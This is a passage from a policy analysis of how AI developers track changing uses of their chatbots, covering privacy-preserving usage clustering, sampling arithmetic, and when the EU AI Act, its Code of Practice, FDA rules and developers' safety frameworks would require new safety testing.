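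Anthropic also now samples some conversations every day, whereas each earlier edition drew on seven days of use. This makes it easier to tell a lasting change from a weekly or yearly cycle. Personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Someone who compared a week in mid-April with a week in May could have mistaken this seasonal drop for a lasting decline in the use of AI for tax advice.

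The new method also makes it harder to compare the June edition with earlier ones. Suppose personal use makes up 45% of chat conversations and 10% of Cowork conversations. An old series covers only chat, while a new one combines the two, with Cowork making up a fifth of the total. The personal share then drops from 45% to 38% (0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 10), even if nobody changes what they do. A new classifier can cause a similar change.

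A developer can measure how much a new classification method shifts its usage figures by running the old and new methods on the same conversations, as Appel and colleagues did in 2025. It could then publish both sets of figures for the overlapping period so that readers can join the two series. It would need to repeat this often, because Anthropic expects the classification of Claude's work to remain "a moving target".

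### Privacy and missing customers

Privacy protections can delay discovery of a new use. Clio's minimum cluster size stops its results from describing one person or a small group, so it can also hide a new use while only a small group has adopted it. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies by outside researchers. In the detection example, raising the minimum from 20 to 80 would delay discovery until month eight, after about 1.27 million requests.

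Anthropic plans this increase because of an outside audit. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from clusters that Anthropic had prepared for outside researchers. They identified no users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that the audit didn't consider a strong enough adversary and that protections of this kind can't guarantee privacy.

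Anthropic follows different rules when it uses Clio to enforce its policies. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these safety runs leave out the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. Staff can trace the results to individual accounts, but only a few authorised people can see them. Anthropic can therefore look for small groups of offenders without publishing anything about them. It could use the same rules to look for small, harmless new uses that need testing, but users might reasonably object to closer scrutiny when nobody suspects them of anything.

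Privacy protections also make mistakes harder to find. In the research runs, nobody reads the conversations behind a cluster, so a badly worded question can produce a false pattern that no one notices. In its pilot, Anthropic (2026) had outside researchers try out their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the original text. But some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

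Some customers are missing from the data. The pilot excluded Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API customers. Anthropic's safety runs include some API traffic but leave out certain organisations with "Zero Retention" agreements.

A developer can at least calculate how much difference the missing customers could make. If it can't see a share z of all use, and untested uses make up a share v of what it can see, then the overall untested share lies between

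(1 − z)v and (1 − z)v + z

With z at 10% and v at 0.4%, the true figure could be from 0.36% to 10.36%. The top of that range assumes everything the missing customers do is untested, which is unlikely, but the developer has no data to rule it out. The developer could ask these customers to let it classify each request on arrival and keep only the totals.

Companies that build products on a model may know more about its use than the developer does, but Rao and colleagues found that practices for sharing this information are still immature. Competition and privacy promises to business customers can prevent sharing. A company may also not know all the ways its employees use AI, because they sometimes use personal accounts.

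### From noticing a use to testing it

Detecting a new use doesn't ensure that anyone tests it. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly. Others wanted "deviation thresholds", which would set how far a measurement could move from its normal level before someone had to review the system. Rao and colleagues list the lack of such baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice. They also found that organisations underuse the data they already collect about how people use their systems.

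Even after a review begins, testers may have no correct answers to compare the model's replies with. Someone has to decide what counts as good advice in the new setting, and this can take longer than running the tests.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how much new or untested use would lead it to repeat its safety tests. Both do act on what they see. OpenAI added its tests for emotional reliance after noticing how many people wanted personal advice, and published the first results about six months after the GPT-4o episode. Anthropic used what it learned from monitoring computer use to refine its safety measures. When a research run reveals misuse, Anthropic passes the combined results to its Safeguards team. Staff make these decisions, and outsiders can't check whether a similar change next year would lead to the same response.

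Developers can also build tests from observed use. According to the entry *Clio* in a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, clusters of real use helped to generate 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in one evaluation. That evaluation measured which tasks the model preferred, as part of a welfare assessment, but a developer could create safety tests in the same way.

A useful trigger would have to allow for growth while the testers work. If a use doubles every month, and it takes d months to confirm the change and finish the tests, then

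trigger = limit / 2ᵈ

Suppose the developer needs two months to test a new use and wants to finish before the use exceeds 1% of requests. It has to start testing by the time the use reaches 0.25%. In the detection example, the use first appears in the clusters at 0.32%, so it would reach 1.28% before the tests were finished. With a sample of 100,000 requests, the developer would probably find the use by the third month, at 0.04% of requests, and could finish testing it at 0.16%.

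## Legal duties when use changes

Developers mostly decide for themselves when a new use calls for new tests. The law could require those tests instead, but product law usually ties safety duties to a product's *intended purpose*, meaning what its maker says it is for. For example, a ladder company has to make its ladders safe to climb, but doesn't have to test them as bridges between roofs. Intended purpose is harder to apply to a chatbot whose maker offers it for almost any task.

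### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems largely by their use. It bans a few uses and classes others as *high-risk*. A system is high-risk if it has a listed use, such as screening job applicants, or if it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a *deployer*.

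The AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose which may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. "Misuse" is slightly misleading, because a harmless or even valuable use can meet this definition. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, along with any further risks that its monitoring reveals.

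A developer may not be able to escape these duties by leaving a system's purpose open. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from May, would treat a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the company presents it as broadly useful without consistently excluding those uses, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the company's marketing promoted it. On this reading, many general chatbots would be high-risk from the start. But the guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

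If a developer excludes high-risk uses, another company that ignores the exclusion can take on the provider's duties. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its new provider. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it.

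The new provider may also get no help from the original developer, which must normally provide technical documents, known ways the system fails, and access for testing. Under the July 2026 amendments, the developer owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The company screening CVs could then owe all of a provider's duties while knowing little about the model, like the tanker operator that lacked the engineering expertise to maintain former military aircraft.

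The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If millions of people each start using a chatbot in a new way at home, it is hard to identify anyone who has changed its intended purpose under Article 25.

### Monitoring high-risk systems

According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies with the EU AI Act. But the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A provider could therefore track how accurately a tool ranks job applicants without recording that managers had begun using it to choose whom to dismiss.

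That would be a narrow reading, since the European Commission's *Recital 155* page explains that monitoring should let providers learn from how their systems are used. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and it could settle the question by asking providers to report the mix of uses of their systems.

A change in how people use an AI system doesn't by itself trigger a new assessment. The Act requires one after a *substantial modification*, which it defines as an unplanned change to the system that affects its compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. A change to the model can meet that definition, but a change in use alone doesn't alter the system.

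None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for listed uses start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research note.

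One new rule requires providers to respond to how people use their systems. On 2 December 2026, a ban began to apply to AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented. It can cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must "correct observed or reported misuse" as well as prevent it. Lawmakers added this duty after the misuse had become widespread. The Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list, which it must review every year, but somebody has to identify each use first.

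### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, whatever their intended purpose. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks specific to those models' advanced capabilities. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. The European Parliament notes that, unlike following an official standard, following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

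The Code comes closest to a general duty to reassess when use changes. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to monitor their models after release, for example through user feedback, incident reports and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. They must update a model's risk report if they have reasonable grounds to think their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems.

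Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The fixed interval helps because updates don't depend on anyone noticing a change. But a use that doubles every month could grow 64-fold between reports.

The Code doesn't give a number for "material". Suppose medical questions grow from 4% to 6% of a chatbot's messages. Its developer could call two percentage points a small change, but on a service as busy as ChatGPT, it would mean about 50 million more medical messages a day. The duty is also limited to systemic risks. Bad medical advice on this scale might qualify, since the Act's definition mentions public health, but a new use that harms a few hundred people probably wouldn't.

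Signatories must at least decide who will watch for changes in use. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that they must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can also become a model provider, but this rarely happens. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, Commission guidance of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the fine-tuning would have to take more than 10²⁵. An ordinary fine-tune for customer service uses a tiny fraction of that.

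Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether the old safety tests still apply. Kaplan's small medical fine-tunes used far less computing power than the threshold but still changed how the models behaved. A company that stays below the threshold has no duties as a provider of the modified model, although it may still become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

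### Medical advice from a general chatbot

If people start asking a general chatbot to diagnose their symptoms, and its developer has never promoted this use, the chatbot is probably not a medical device under EU law. Whether software counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intended, and the recitals of the medical device law exclude general-purpose software even when people use it in healthcare. The European Commission's draft guidelines confirm that the AI Act doesn't extend product laws to products they didn't already cover.

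Giving medical advice to private individuals isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses either, though triaging emergency patients is. Under the draft guidelines, a chatbot could therefore be high-risk because an employer might use it to screen applicants, but not because patients rely on it for a diagnosis.

If the chatbot runs on one of the most capable models, the model's developer must still track and report serious incidents, including any death or serious harm to health that the system led to "directly or indirectly". The developer might therefore have to report a death linked to bad advice, but not the earlier growth in medical questions. If the developer has signed the Code, however, that growth could require a new risk report.

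American law starts from a similar idea. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper without the force of guidance, says the makers of general models don't usually intend them as medical devices. Another company may adapt such a model into a medical device. The FDA acknowledges that the limits of a system's intended use may be hard to confirm when the system can handle new and varied tasks.

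If a developer knows that people use its chatbot for medical purposes, that knowledge may count as evidence that it intended this use. The FDA can infer intended use from advertising and the circumstances of sale as well as from the label. Under a 2021 rule, the maker of an authorised device isn't taken to intend an off-label use merely because it knows that doctors use the device that way. The rule doesn't settle the question for these chatbots, which aren't authorised devices and are used mostly by patients.

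In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for health questions, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI built the product to meet demand it had noticed, but its statement about intended use still matters legally. The same month, the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports medical decisions. The exemption for such software covers recommendations to health professionals, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that a company sold to patients for diagnosis.

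The table shows who would probably have to monitor the medical use, report harm and test the system again.

| How the medical use arises | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Users start it themselves | Nobody under device law; the model's developer has some duties if the model carries systemic risk | Probably nobody under device law |
| The developer promotes the chatbot for diagnosis | The developer, as maker of a medical device | The developer, as maker of a medical device |
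| Another company sells a diagnosis app built on the model | The app company | The app company |

Usage drift usually happens in the way the first row describes, where the legal duties are weakest. Developers could still face negligence claims, and the lawsuits over ChatGPT may show how far courts expect them to act on what they know about their users. But a lawsuit normally comes after someone has suffered harm.

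Even treating the chatbot as a device wouldn't guarantee thorough testing. Kim (2026) reports in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, 96% of them because they were "substantially equivalent" to products already on sale. Kim criticises the FDA for moving safety assessment from before sale to after it. He argues that this works only with strong monitoring and quick intervention, and he thinks the FDA's record on both is poor. He also counts off-label use among the main problems with current device regulation. Usage drift is a reason for more monitoring after sale, but Kim's criticism implies that monitoring is a bad substitute for testing the uses a company already knows about.

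### Developers' own safety frameworks

Leading developers also publish frameworks that describe when they will reassess a model. Most triggers concern the model's capabilities. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed a full new assessment once it became notably more capable, for example after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. A revision in February 2026 added regular risk reports, which can take new uses into account even if the model's capabilities have not jumped.

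The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a broader trigger. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes make the earlier assessment out of date. That could include a move from chat to agents when OpenAI launches a new product. It wouldn't clearly include users finding a new purpose for an existing product.

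These frameworks focus on catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons, so a rise in medical questions would mostly fall outside them. OpenAI responded to the growth of personal advice by adding to its ordinary safety tests.

### Whether a change in use should require new tests

The main argument for a legal duty is that the existing triggers miss an important way for safety evidence to become outdated. A duty based on observed use would also be easier for developers to meet than one based on prediction, because they wouldn't have to guess every use in advance. For hosted models, the duty would fall on the company with the best data. Testing a use that has already been observed can also require few resources.

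Testing costs more when the answers are hard to judge. OpenAI brought in clinicians for its work on mental health, but a small company couldn't do that for each new use. Some developers might block uses they couldn't afford to test, including valuable ones. A sensible law would exempt small services or limit the duty to uses that could cause serious harm.

Privacy is a stronger objection to measuring usage when the conversations involve sensitive subjects. To notice that people are asking about illnesses, a developer has to process those conversations, and EU data protection law treats health data as especially sensitive. The amended AI Act allows some use of sensitive data to detect bias, but that permission doesn't cover measuring usage in general. Even a developer that kept only the totals would need a legal basis for processing the messages. For open-weight models, the duty to measure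 usage would have to fall on the companies that host them.

Thresholds are also easy to manipulate. If the law required new tests once a use reached 1% of requests, a developer whose system gave medical advice in 10% of requests could avoid the tests by splitting that use into 20 specialties of 0.5% each. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting broad categories for the most serious harms and counting the people affected as well as the share of requests.

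A duty that begins only when a developer observes a change would also give developers a reason not to look for one. The law would therefore have to require a minimum amount of sampling, at least for large hosted services. Developers could propose their own thresholds and publish them before release, and a regulator could reject any that were too lax. Thresholds could then differ between products, and it would still be possible to check whether a developer had followed its own.
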